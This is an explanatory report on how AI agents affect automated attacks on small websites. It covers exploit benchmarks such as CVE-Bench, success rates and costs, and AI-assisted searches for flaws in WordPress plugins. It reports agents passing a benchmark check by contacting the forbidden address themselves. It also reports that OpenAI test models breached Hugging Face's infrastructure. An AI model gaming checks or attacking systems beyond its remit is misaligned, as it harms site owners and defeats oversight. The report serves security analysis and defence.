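# AI-enabled automated attacks on websites and the threat to small sites

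## How ordinary websites are attacked, and what a language model can add

An automated attack on websites uses one program to try to break into many sites, usually through a flaw in software they all run. Criminals mounted such attacks long before language models existed. A language model with the right tools can now do some of the work that used to need a skilled person, such as searching a program's code for flaws and writing a working attack on one. The worry is greatest for small sites, because the firms, schools, clubs, charities and individuals who own them use cheap shared hosting and seldom employ anyone to look after security.

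### What a small website consists of

A small site runs on software from different makers. The site sits on a server, a computer on which a hosting company usually keeps many customers' sites. The server runs PHP, a programming language that assembles each page when a visitor asks for it. A content-management system (CMS), such as WordPress, Drupal or Joomla, runs on PHP and lets people run a website without writing code. The CMS has a core, which its own developers maintain. The owner adds a theme, which sets the look of the site, and plugins, which add features such as contact forms, shops and booking calendars and come mostly from third parties.

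No single person updates all of this. The host sets the PHP version, and an owner can ask for a newer one but cannot repair PHP. Sometimes the host can protect a site without the owner doing anything. When the PHP project fixed two critical flaws in October 2026, Stewart (2026), in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, told that hosting service's customers that they didn't need to act because the company had already protected their sites. The WordPress documentation page *Update Types* explains that WordPress core installs minor releases, which carry the security fixes, automatically by default. Plugins and themes do so only when the WordPress security team pushes out a fix for a critical flaw. Owners can switch on automatic updates for the rest, but they have to know about the setting. If a club's volunteer webmaster left three years ago, its site may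 well have a patched core and three-year-old plugins.

Plugins also contain most of the flaws. Casares (2026), in *WordPress vulnerabilities in 2026*, counted 59,713 recorded flaws in the WordPress ecosystem over all years, of which 91% were in plugins, 7.4% in themes and 1.5% in core. The official repository holds over 60,000 plugins and anyone may submit one, according to *Plug 'n' Pray* (2026), so code quality varies despite reviews. The yearly count of new flaws keeps rising, but Casares attributes much of the growth to more people looking for them, so the code is not necessarily getting worse.

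WordPress ran 41.1% of all websites on 11 August 2026, and 59.1% of those with an identifiable CMS, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of WordPress* (2026). PHP was used by 70.2% of the sites whose server language W3Techs could determine on 26 August, according to its *Usage statistics of server-side programming languages for websites* (2026). *WordPress powers 30% of the web in 2026* (2026), by the plugin vendor GravityKit, reports a lower WordPress share of 30.4% for October, using data from the HTTP Archive, a regular crawl of the web. The HTTP Archive counts subdomains separately and leaves out sites with very little traffic, so it misses many of the smallest sites.

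Absolute numbers of sites are much less reliable than shares. *Хакери використовують помилки WordPress, ставлячи під загрозу мільйони вебсайтів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, gave estimates of about 90 million to over 400 million vulnerable sites after WordPress fixed two critical flaws in July 2026. The lower estimate is based on a consultant's sample of some 3,500 sites, of which fewer than 15% were vulnerable. That share yields 90 million only if the world has about 600 million WordPress sites. By comparison, the HTTP Archive's whole sample, which covers sites running any software, is roughly 8.5 million.

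### Why anyone attacks a small site

Even a bakery's website, which holds few secrets, can be useful to attackers because it has visitors who trust it, a standing with search engines, and a server that somebody else pays for. The security company Sucuri found signs of infection on about 1.1 million websites in 2024. Its *SiteCheck Malware Trends Report 2024* sorts the infections by what the attackers were after. It found that 74.7% served malware or redirected visitors to scams, and 38.4% planted spam to lift other pages in search results. Card theft made up 1.7%, unwanted advertising 1.5% and defacement 0.8%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one site can fall into several categories. Sucuri's scanner looks at a site from outside, as a visitor would, so it cannot detect that someone has copied a customer database.

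Some attackers combine these aims. Wordfence's *A Deep Dive into a Modular Malware Family* (2025) describes malware whose different versions stole card details and WordPress logins. One version ran the attackers' control system on the infected sites. Other attackers mainly use the site to attack other people. The criminal group SocGholish puts fake browser updates on legitimate WordPress sites. If a visitor installs one, the group gains access to the visitor's computer, and it has allegedly passed such access on to ransomware gangs. Shadowserver (2026), a non-profit that warns the owners of hacked systems, notified people about 1.44 million instances of WordPress sites that had been available to SocGholish over three years.

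Shadowserver counted a site as compromised when SocGholish held its usernames and passwords, whereas a compromise normally means a successful attack that gives the attacker access to or control of a site. The Dutch police removed malware or backdoors from a much smaller number of sites, 14,971. The likely ways in include guessed, reused or stolen passwords as well as software flaws, so much ordinary website crime may not require a flaw in the site's software.

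### Flaws, fixes and the words for them

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. For example, a flaw in a booking plugin might let any visitor see the list of customers. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a vulnerability, and a proof of concept is an exploit written to show that this is possible. The most serious flaws allow remote code execution, which means an attacker can run their own program on someone else's server over the network. The attacker can then add administrator accounts or change pages.

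Known flaws get a public identifier called a CVE. An emergency WordPress release on 17 July 2026 fixed two flaws, each with its own CVE, that together let attackers run code remotely on a site without an account. Both flaws were in the WordPress core. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Critical WordPress vulnerabilities drive active global exploitation* (2026) that a core flaw gives attackers far more targets than a flaw in one plugin, and that they need less searching to find them.

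Severity has a standard scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), from 0 to 10. In version 3 a score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and anything below that low. The score depends on such things as whether the attacker needs an account, whether a victim has to click on something, and how much data the attacker can read. WPVulnerability's *How dangerous are WordPress vulnerabilities?* (2026) covers the flaws published from January to November 2026:

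| Share of scored WordPress flaws | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high | 29.4% | 44.3% |
| No account needed | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| No action by a victim needed | 55.3% | 76.8% |

The lower two rows matter most for automation, because a program can use the flaws in them without help from anyone on the site. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rates 32% of the 2026 flaws as automatable. A CVSS score doesn't account for how many sites have a flaw, so a 9.8 in a plugin that forty sites use is a smaller problem for the web than a 7.5 in WordPress core.

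A zero-day is a vulnerability that had no fix when someone found or used it. A one-day is a vulnerability that has been disclosed or fixed but is still open on sites that have not updated. The two core flaws of July were zero-days when researchers found them, and became one-days on 17 July for every site that had missed the release. Arghire (2026) reported in *Fresh WordPress Vulnerability in Attackers' Crosshairs* that attackers targeted another newly patched WordPress flaw in October. The time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's public disclosure and the first observed attack.

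Defenders try to prepare for that interval through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw keeps it private until the maintainers release a fix. In July researchers withheld the technical details even after the release to give owners time to update, but proofs of concept appeared soon afterwards, and confirmed attacks followed. For sites that could not update at once, Mishcon de Reya suggested a web application firewall as a stopgap. This is a filter in front of a site that blocks requests resembling known attacks. To learn what attackers are trying, researchers also set up honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. A honeypot might be a shop with an outdated plugin and no customers, where almost any request is suspicious.

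### A mass attack in five stages

Mass exploitation means automatically trying the same attack against many sites. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides computer intrusions into seven steps, but five are enough for websites: finding a flaw, writing an exploit, locating sites that run the flawed software, trying the exploit on each one, and using the access. The language models discussed here work as agents, running in a loop with tools such as a code reader, a browser or a command line. An agent testing a plugin might read its code, try an idea on a practice copy, look at the error message and try again.

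Machines were already finding flaws before that. A fuzzer is a program that feeds unusual input to software and watches for misbehaviour, and *Plug 'n' Pray* mentions one for WordPress plugins that has uncovered a large number of vulnerabilities. But a fuzzer needs a visible sign of failure. The most common class of new WordPress flaw in early 2026 was missing authorisation, which accounted for 753 of the 2,738 flaws in Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). A plugin with this flaw carries out a request without checking whether the person is allowed to make it. Nothing crashes, so finding the flaw requires working out what the function is for and who should have access to it. A model that reads code can attempt this for thousands of plugins that no expert would have had time to open.

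Attackers could already look up exploits for many known flaws instead of writing their own. By 2022, Exploit-DB, a public catalogue, had a section for WordPress. Its titles were so regular that the software in *ExploitWP2Docker* (2022) could read the product and version from them and build a matching practice site. A language model could help attackers when the catalogue has no entry for a flaw, or none yet. In the July case, AI helped both to find the flaws and to turn them into attacks, according to *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* (Constantin, 2026).

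Finding the sites is routine. The HTTP Archive identifies the content management systems of millions of sites in a single crawl, using each site's home page and one inner page. Attackers can use similar methods, and a language model would probably add little, except perhaps for unusual software that existing tools cannot identify.

A simple script is enough for the bulk attacks that come next. Wordfence's firewall, which runs on over five million sites, blocked or logged 9.1 billion exploit and probing requests in the first quarter of 2026, and blocked 16 billion attempts to guess passwords. On average, that is at most about 20 exploit and probing requests and 36 password guesses per site per day. Nine internet addresses sent some 70 million requests each. Exploit attempts are counted whether or not they succeed, and many target plugin flaws at least a year old. A script that fails on a site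 with a slightly unusual set-up moves on, while an agent could investigate the failure and adjust. An agent costs money for every site it examines, so using one is profitable only if the site is worth more to the attacker than that cost. One group may already be combining scripts and agents. Koudal's *WordPress security warnings* cites research by the security company SOCRadar on CyberXero, which sells access to hacked sites and runs up to 51 AI agents on top of standard attack tools.

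Attackers also partly automated what they did with sites after breaking in. In one 2024 campaign that Sucuri tracked, a network of bots monitored infected sites and reactivated malicious plugins that had been turned off. In other campaigns, software chose which scam to show each visitor based on their location, browser and operating system. A language model could write more convincing lures in more languages, or search the contents of ten thousand compromised sites for the few that deserve a criminal's personal attention.

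On this account the room for change is widest in finding flaws and writing exploits, and narrowest in locating sites and sending requests.

### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is what attackers can do with AI beyond what they could already do with existing tools. An agent that writes an exploit in an hour adds a great deal if no exploit exists, but almost nothing if one has been in a public catalogue since 2022. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's threshold for dangerous cyber capability, which refers to "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", and objects that the developer never defines how much is material. The cleanest way to measure uplift would be a controlled trial that gives the model to one of two comparable groups.

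*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) distinguishes two ways AI can help attackers. Capability uplift lets more people carry out attacks they couldn't before, while throughput uplift increases the scale and speed of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures uplift as a ratio, dividing the average risk with AI by the average risk without it, so 1 means no difference and 2 means twice the risk. Both averages are based on estimates by human experts or by models standing in for them.

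The ratio depends heavily on how attackers get into sites today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they take over 1,000 sites a month, 900 with stolen passwords or old exploits and 100 with new exploits. If AI doubles the number taken over with new exploits and the rest stays the same, the total rises to only 1,100, an uplift of 1.1. The real proportions are hard to find. In Sucuri's *2023 Hacked Website & Malware Threat Report*, 14% of the compromised sites had a vulnerable plugin or theme when Sucuri cleaned them and 39% of CMS installations were out of date at the time of infection, but neither figure shows how the attackers got in.

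No one kind of evidence settles how much AI changes for small sites. The available kinds bear on different questions:

| Evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Controlled tests of agents | Can a model carry out a given stage when the conditions are known? |
| Searches for unknown flaws | Can models find flaws in real plugins that people had missed? |
| The WordPress and PHP cases of 2026 | How quickly did discovery, fix and attack follow one another, and what part did AI play? |
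| Reports on attackers | Do criminals use models, and for which stages? |
| Attack counts and honeypots | What are attackers trying, how often, and how soon after disclosure? |
| Maintainers' records | How many reports are real, and do fixes keep up? |
| Experience of protection | Which defences reach sites whose owners do nothing? |
| Estimates of uplift | How much more harm results than would have occurred without AI? |

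## Controlled tests of agents against vulnerable web applications

In a controlled test, researchers install software with a known flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack can't harm anyone, and have an agent attack it. They can then measure how often the agent succeeds, what each run costs and how much it helps to describe the flaw to the agent beforehand.

### The experiments of 2024

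*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI agent on 15 flaws, 14 from the CVE database and one from an academic paper. Three were in WordPress plugins, and the rest were in other web applications, Python packages and server software. The agent consisted of 91 lines of code around OpenAI's GPT-4. It had a browser, a command line, web search and the public description of each flaw. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) within five tries per flaw. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none. Two widely used open-source scanners also had no successes, although they could not run on every flaw.

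When the researchers withheld the description, the agent's success rate fell to 7%, or one flaw out of 15. The agent still identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases, but it could exploit only one of them. WordPress also slowed it down. One plugin flaw took nearly 49 actions per run on average, and in one successful attack the agent spent 70 of its 100 steps finding its way around the site.

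With only 15 flaws, each one moves the score by almost seven percentage points, and the researchers could include only flaws they had reproduced. Memorized training data probably explains little of the result, because 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those 11. Web search is a bigger concern, since it may have led the agent to exploits that were already published.

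Two months later the same group tested agents without giving them descriptions of the flaws. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) used one agent to explore the site and plan, a second to manage, and six specialists, most of them equipped for a single class of attack. According to *AutoPentest* (2025), which describes a later system of the same kind, the first version of the study covered 15 flaws and reported 53% success within five tries. The revised version covers 14 flaws and reports 42% success within five tries and 18% on a single try. A single GPT-4 agent without descriptions succeeded about half as often within five tries.

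Every flaw in the study already had a public CVE, although the paper's title uses the term "zero-day". The researchers withheld the CVE descriptions from the agents and made sure that the agents did not look them up. Later tests use "zero-day" just as loosely, so "undescribed" is the safer word for this condition.

Both studies are now more than two years old, and their absolute numbers are weak evidence about current models. Their main finding, that a description helps a great deal, still holds for weaker agents, but the newest models may need one much less.

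### CVE-Bench and its scores

The Illinois group behind these studies then built a larger test, *CVE-Bench* (2025). Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues started from the CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept 40 critical, reproducible flaws in free and open-source web applications. Twelve are in content-management software, including WordPress plugins. Seven are in AI applications and six in business-management tools. Each flaw took the team 5 to 24 hours, because they had to install the flawed software and produce a working exploit to prove that the task could be solved.

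An agent can face each flaw in two conditions. In the one-day condition it gets the short description from the US government's vulnerability database. In the undescribed condition, which CVE-Bench calls zero-day, it gets the site's address and a list of goals. There are eight goals:

- make the site stop responding
- read files on the server
- create a file on the server
- read a protected table in the database
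- change the database
- log in as the administrator
- raise an ordinary user's privileges
- make the server contact a forbidden address

An agent passes if it achieves any one of the eight goals, which a program running beside the application checks. The rules forbid guessing passwords, so the test leaves out one of the most common attacks on real sites. It also misses any successful attack outside the eight goals.

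The first scores, from March 2025, were low. Three agent designs used the model GPT-4o, at an average cost of $0.60 to $1.70 per task. Agents often explored too little or misused their tools. Some concentrated so heavily on the login form that they missed flaws elsewhere, although in one case the form had an easier flaw than the intended one and the agent got in that way. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, list the best results then and since:

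| Date | Agent and condition | Single try | Within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original agents, undescribed | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| March 2025 | Original agents, one-day | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| January 2026 | PenForge, own settings | 20.5% | 30.0% |
| February 2026 | AXE, own settings | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, undescribed | 90.0% | not given |

(The original paper's results section also mentions 25% for the one-day condition, which does not match the 13% in its abstract.)

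The last row comes from OpenAI's own testing, described in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026). OpenAI uses 34 of the 40 tasks in the original version 1.0 because it had trouble porting the other six. The agent gets no description or source code, and its score is the single-attempt success rate averaged over three runs. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.3-Codex and above GPT-5.2. OpenAI's security experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward. That may be true for an expert, but a year earlier agents had failed on nine out of ten of them.

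The table isn't a fair comparison, because the agents differ in their models, tools and settings, and in some cases in the version of the test. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* and found that methods of assessment are often impossible to compare. Still, other measurements show the same trend. In capture-the-flag exercises, a player has to break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI's score on one such exercise rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

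OpenAI treats CVE-Bench as a limited measure of overall cyber risk because the benchmark covers only web applications, and the company considers flaws in operating systems more important for serious attacks. But small-site owners run web applications, so even a model that does well only on those would be worrying for them.

The headline scores for models released later in 2026 come from other tests. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which uses flaws in open-source projects, and 39.5% on ExploitGym. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 42.4% on ExploitGym for that later model. On a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without the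 safeguards that apply to ordinary users. None of these tests is specific to websites, so they support the general trend but do not provide a success rate for attacks on, say, booking plugins.

Price matters as much as top performance to anyone attacking small sites. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers a flagship model and two cheaper ones. The company treats all three as "High" in cybersecurity, so it no longer reserves that label for its most expensive model. OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, and it applies the label as a precaution when it cannot rule that ability out.

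### Rebuilding attacks from public reports

CVE-Bench gives the agent a site that is already running. Someone who wants to turn a new security notice into an exploit usually has to set up the vulnerable software first, and two 2025 studies include that step.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, began with 744 web flaws from a public database. They dropped projects larger than 30 megabytes, which left 224 flaws, and then kept 80 that had accessible source code and recent reports. These cover seven classes of flaw and six programming languages, including PHP. The researchers tested 20 agents on three flaws, then tested the best three agents on all 80.

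The agents did reasonably well on simple flaws in code libraries. They consistently failed on services that need several components to work together, such as an application with its own database and user accounts. Often an agent ran its exploit code without triggering the flaw, because it had misconfigured the software or could not get past the login. Performance fell by over 33% when the agents had incomplete login details. Some of these failures come from installation and would not affect someone attacking a site that is already running, but the login problem would remain, since a stranger has no account on a club's website unless it allows visitors to register.

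Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, had much more success with CVE-GENIE, a system they built specifically to reproduce known vulnerabilities. It reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.40. In an earlier project cited in the paper, experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 vulnerabilities by hand, or nearly ten hours each.

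The software around the model probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Ullah and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, could not complete the whole process for a single CVE. Their 51% success rate covers 22 programming languages and all kinds of software, so the rate for WordPress plugins could be higher or lower. CVE-GENIE also had access to the source code, the fix and, in some cases, a published exploit. The result matters most for flaws that have a public fix but no public exploit, because a few dollars is a low price for a working exploit and owners of small sites are often slow to update.

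### Passing a test without the intended attack

A benchmark score can overstate an agent's skill. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that CVE-Bench had failed to meet two conditions they set for a sound test. A task should be solvable only by an agent that has the ability being tested, and the scoring program should record a success only when the agent has succeeded.

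The larger error affected the scoring of attacks that make the database pause. The scoring program looked for the pause command in the database's log without checking that the database had carried it out, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. The other error affected the goal of making the site's server contact a forbidden address. Agents could pass by contacting the address themselves, and success rates fell by 10 points once the researchers prevented this.

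CVE-Bench 2.0 includes both corrections. Version 2.1 also made one goal stricter by requiring an agent to run code on the server, when previously it only had to upload a file. While using version 2.1, Fan and colleagues found another mistake, which particularly affected the WordPress tasks. The scoring program could record the database's starting state before WordPress had finished setting itself up, and might then count WordPress's own changes as a successful attack. They fixed this for their experiments.

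OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on version 1.0, which lacks the corrections, so it is unclear how much of the model's 90% score comes from scoring errors. As a rough check, subtracting the full 42.5 points that the first two errors added to older agents' scores would leave 47.5%, still about six times the 8% of March 2025. But the errors may have raised the newer model's score by more than that, or hardly at all. A run on version 2.1 would show how much they contributed.

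Prior exposure to the flaws may also inflate scores. Those in CVE-Bench had been public for some 20 months by February 2026, so a recent model's training data may include the descriptions, the fixes or even the exploits. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which agents solved 14.4% of the tasks in a reused set of capture-the-flag challenges but only 6.3% of those in live competitions. Giving one agent web search nearly doubled its score, from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions. GPT-6 Astra may show a similar gap, as noze lists its score as 100% on ExploitBench and 39% on a version labelled June–August 2026. Such gaps could also arise because the newer tasks are harder.

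If a model recalls an old exploit, its score is poor evidence that it could find a new flaw. But a site with a three-year-old plugin is just as exposed whether the model recalls the attack or works it out. Recall does reduce the uplift the model gives an attacker, who could have looked up the same exploit.

In August 2026, Milner and colleagues also audited 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag challenges, following each agent's actions step by step to see how it reached its answer. Depending on the benchmark, agents had demonstrated an exploit for only 62% to 87% of the flags they recovered. In the other cases, the agent might have found the flag in a readable file, worked it out or remembered it. Counting only demonstrated exploits lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the models' ranking. Memorisation seems to have been rare. Of 127 flags that first appeared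 in an agent's reasoning, human reviewers judged that the agent had worked out 115 and remembered nine. Two language models did most of the labelling, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, was also among the six tested. Security researchers who rechecked a sample agreed with the labels in about nine in ten cases.

Tests can also underestimate an agent. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined a task meant to test whether an agent can remember information and use it later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed, but in many runs it had never found the information. A hint about the kind of service it was dealing with raised the share of runs in which it found the information from 65.5% to 95.4%. The same hint worsened the results for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. A list of what agents cannot do may therefore apply only to one model with one set of instructions, and it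 can be out of date by the next generation of models.

### One try or many

In the 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, allowing more tries raised GPT-4's success rate from 40% on a single try to 87% of the flaws within five. If every try had an independent 40% chance of success, all five would fail about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so the agent would exploit about 92% of the flaws at least once. The actual figure was a little lower because the agent failed on two of the flaws every time.

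A run cost $3.52 on average, so five runs cost $17.60. At a 40% success rate, each successful exploit cost $8.80 on average. The researchers estimated that a human expert would cost $25 per flaw, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour.

The repeated-try rate is the better guide to an agent's ability to write exploits. WordPress plugins in the official repository are free to download, so an attacker can practise on a private copy, where failed tries cost a few dollars and alert nobody. One success is enough, because a simple script can then try the same exploit on every site that runs the plugin. The single-try rate matters more when an agent works directly on a live site, since each failure may get it noticed or blocked. OpenAI reports single tries on CVE-Bench partly because a consistent model costs less to run and is more likely to evade systems that look for large numbers of attempts.

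More tries don't always help, though. Fan and colleagues ran a basic agent 16 times on each flaw in CVE-Bench 2.1. With Kimi-K2.5, the best of their four openly available models, it exploited these shares of the flaws:

| Condition | 1 try | 4 tries | 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undescribed | 18.3% | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| One-day | 26.1% | 34.5% | 37.5% |

The agent exploited roughly the same eight of the 40 flaws nearly every time and never exploited the others. If it had instead had an independent 18.3% chance of exploiting each flaw on every try, 16 tries would have exploited about 96% of them. Repeated tries helped more when the agent had the description, presumably because it could then exploit some additional flaws on a lucky run.

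Revising the agent between runs helped more than rerunning it unchanged. CyberEvolver changes the agent's instructions and tools after each failure. With the same model and at most 16 runs, its success rate was 37.5% when the flaws were not described to the agent and 45.0% when they were. A plateau like the one in the table partly reflects the agent's set-up, so it doesn't establish the limit of what the model could do.

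### What a sandbox leaves out

In CVE-Bench, the agent knows its target's address and that the target is vulnerable. An attacker on the open web has to find out which sites have the flaw, and most may not. Of the WordPress sites that a consultant sampled after the July 2026 fixes, fewer than 15% were vulnerable. An agent that could break into 90% of vulnerable sites would succeed on fewer than 14 of every 100 such sites, but every attempt would cost money. That favours using the agent once to write the exploit, then using a script to try it on each site.

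A benchmark that tests each flaw in only one set-up also doesn't measure how well an agent adapts to the differences between real sites. The same plugin may run on different PHP versions, next to other plugins that change how it behaves, or with the flawed feature switched off. Liu and colleagues' agents had trouble with configuration and logins, which suggests that such differences matter.

Defences are the other big omission. OpenAI says that even its more realistic test, a simulated company network, lacks the defences and monitoring of a hardened target and has fewer distractions than a network in daily use. The models do worse in its tests that include defences. GPT-5.4 failed a scenario that required it to avoid detection rules and another that involved getting around a network firewall, although GPT-5.3-Codex had passed the firewall scenario. In tests by the security company Irregular,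 GPT-5.4 succeeded on 73% of challenges in finding and exploiting flaws but on only 48% of those that called for evading detection or other defences. These scenarios imitate company networks, so they don't show how often an agent would get an exploit past the kind of web application firewall that a small site might use.

A sandbox without defences is a more realistic model of a village football club's website than of a bank's. Many small sites have no firewall beyond what their host provides and nobody reading their logs, so an agent's score in an undefended test may be closer to how it would perform against them.

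There is also direct evidence that success in tests can carry over to real systems. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. OpenAI investigated and found that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing them on a benchmark and had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks for the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, but a school or a bakery would have to rely on its hosting company to do so.

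## Researchers' searches for unknown flaws in plugins

In 2026, several researchers published searches that used AI models to look for unknown flaws in current plugin code. These searches are closer to what an attacker looking for a zero-day would do than benchmarks are, because benchmarks use flaws that have already been found. In a search, nobody knows in advance whether a plugin has a flaw, and someone has to check the model's findings.

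### Three hundred flaws in 72 hours

The security companies TrendAI (part of Trend Micro) and CHT Security ran the largest search together, and their researchers presented it at the security conference Ekoparty Miami in May 2026. According to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, they spent three days building a system that read plugin code and tested suspected flaws in a sandbox. It found more than 300 critical zero-days in WordPress plugins in 72 hours of scanning. The researchers checked every finding by hand and reported it privately before going public.

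Steven Yu, a threat researcher at TrendAI, put the average cost at about $20 per flaw. He based this on the project's use of about 222 million tokens, the small pieces of text that model providers charge for. The $20 therefore leaves out the three days of building and the human checking, which took 30 to 60 minutes per flaw. For 300 flaws, the checking alone would take 150 to 300 hours, or roughly four to eight working weeks for one person.

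The figure of $20 per flaw is a rough guide, even as a price for the model alone. It works out at about $27 per million tokens, while *Plug 'n' Pray*, a smaller search described below, used about 300 million tokens for $258, or less than $1 per million. Different models and discounts for text that a model has already read could explain some of this roughly thirtyfold gap. Because prices vary so much, another team could pay far less or far more than $20 per flaw.

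Help Net Security's account doesn't include the number of plugins scanned or how many sites use the flawed ones. The only popularity figure it gives is that one flawed plugin had more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Stars are a kind of bookmark and don't show how many websites run a plugin.

The number of false candidates is also missing. Sandbox testing removed more than 80% of them, but the work left for people depends on how many there were at the start. If the model had proposed 300 real flaws and 1,200 false ones, removing 80% of the false ones would leave 240, so 44% of the candidates people had to check would still be false.

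It is also unclear how the researchers defined "critical". Wordfence's profile *Chiao-Lin Yu (Steven Meow)*, of a Trend Micro researcher who is probably the same Yu, lists 17 flaws published between February and July 2026. Two scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, three were rated high and 12 were rated medium. Five of the 17 could be exploited only by someone who was already an administrator of the site. The profile doesn't disprove the larger number, since colleagues may have been credited with other flaws and many may still be unpublished. But Wordfence classed only 158 of the WordPress flaws published in the first quarter of 2026 as "high threat". Either the search was extraordinarily productive, or the researchers used "critical" more loosely than Wordfence uses "high threat".

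The system got stuck when an exploit needed a working payment key, a valid user account or a code sent by text message. In some cases, a person had to decide whether a feature was dangerous or intended. But the agent once combined two weaknesses in a plugin into a working attack without anyone suggesting it. Yu warned that spending $20 would not uncover a flaw in every WordPress site, and that the price might not hold for other software, because the quality of plugin code varies so much.

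### A beginner's search

Yu and his colleagues are professionals, but Otto (2026), a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop, had no coding experience. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* describes how Otto used two free models to find a flaw in a plugin with more than 40,000 active installations. Finding, testing and reporting the flaw took six hours.

The models helped Otto a lot. Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 suggested what kind of plugin to examine, explained unfamiliar terms and gave instructions for going through the code, some of which Otto followed before understanding them. But Otto was a reporter who covered security, not a typical beginner. Otto knew the industry in outline, remembered past attacks on similar software and had contacts and reading to draw on when deciding what was worth reporting.

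Otto reproduced the attack on a test installation, so confirmation of the flaw did not depend on the models. Otto reported the flaw on 30 October through Patchstack, a company that handles reports of WordPress flaws. Patchstack validated it within 24 hours, and it received a CVE. The plugin's developers released a fix on 8 November, two weeks before CyberScoop published the story.

Otto's technical report, *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (2026), gives the flaw a score of 8.8, which is high severity, although CyberScoop's summary of the story calls it critical. An attacker needs no account on the site but must trick a logged-in administrator into opening a malicious page, which makes the flaw poorly suited to mass exploitation. The flaw remained because the developers had only partly fixed an earlier one, which had been public since July. A faulty repair may be easier to find than a flaw in code that nobody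 has questioned before.

Otto concluded that thousands of other people must be discovering that they can do the same. Data from Wordfence's bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws, support at least part of this. According to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports whose finders said they had used "some form of AI" rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% in the spring of 2026. The finders had little reason to lie, because Wordfence pays the same either way. But "some form of AI" could mean anything from asking a chatbot about one function to running an agent on hundreds of plugins. The figures also count reports rather than people, so a few prolific finders could account for much of the rise.

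The number of submissions grew by 453% from October 2025. If the AI share in October was also about 16%, then reports made with AI rose roughly twentyfold, while those made without it about doubled. So AI probably accounts for most, but not all, of the growth. Submissions include duplicates and false alarms, and their growing number is a problem for the people who sort through them.

### Searches that count the plugins

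A search is much more informative when the researchers say how many plugins they examined. *Plug 'n' Pray* does this best. It describes running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, on the 300 most-installed WordPress plugins, which account for about 75% of all active installations from the official repository. The agent looked only for log files that a stranger might be able to read. Such files can contain passwords or personal data.

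The agent produced results for 287 plugins. It identified 81 log files in 62 of them, and the author's manual check found that the details it gave were correct for 79 of the files. None of the files was exposed on a default installation, mostly because the plugins create them only after an owner changes a setting. The search cost about $258, or 91 cents per plugin.

The study also shows why a language model can be worth paying for. A simple script written for comparison flagged 107 plugins that the agent had not, and 100 of those were false alarms. The other seven did write log files, but the agent had run out of time on six and missed one.

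The security company Intruder searched the 200 most popular plugins using a conventional code scanner and language models. In *A 0-day vending machine*, Pizzey describes one flaw it found, in a plugin with over 300,000 users, that could let an attacker read a site's database. The flaw affects only sites that also run WooCommerce, a very common shop plugin. Intruder says it has found other flaws but can't name them until the plugins' makers have had time to respond, and it gives no total.

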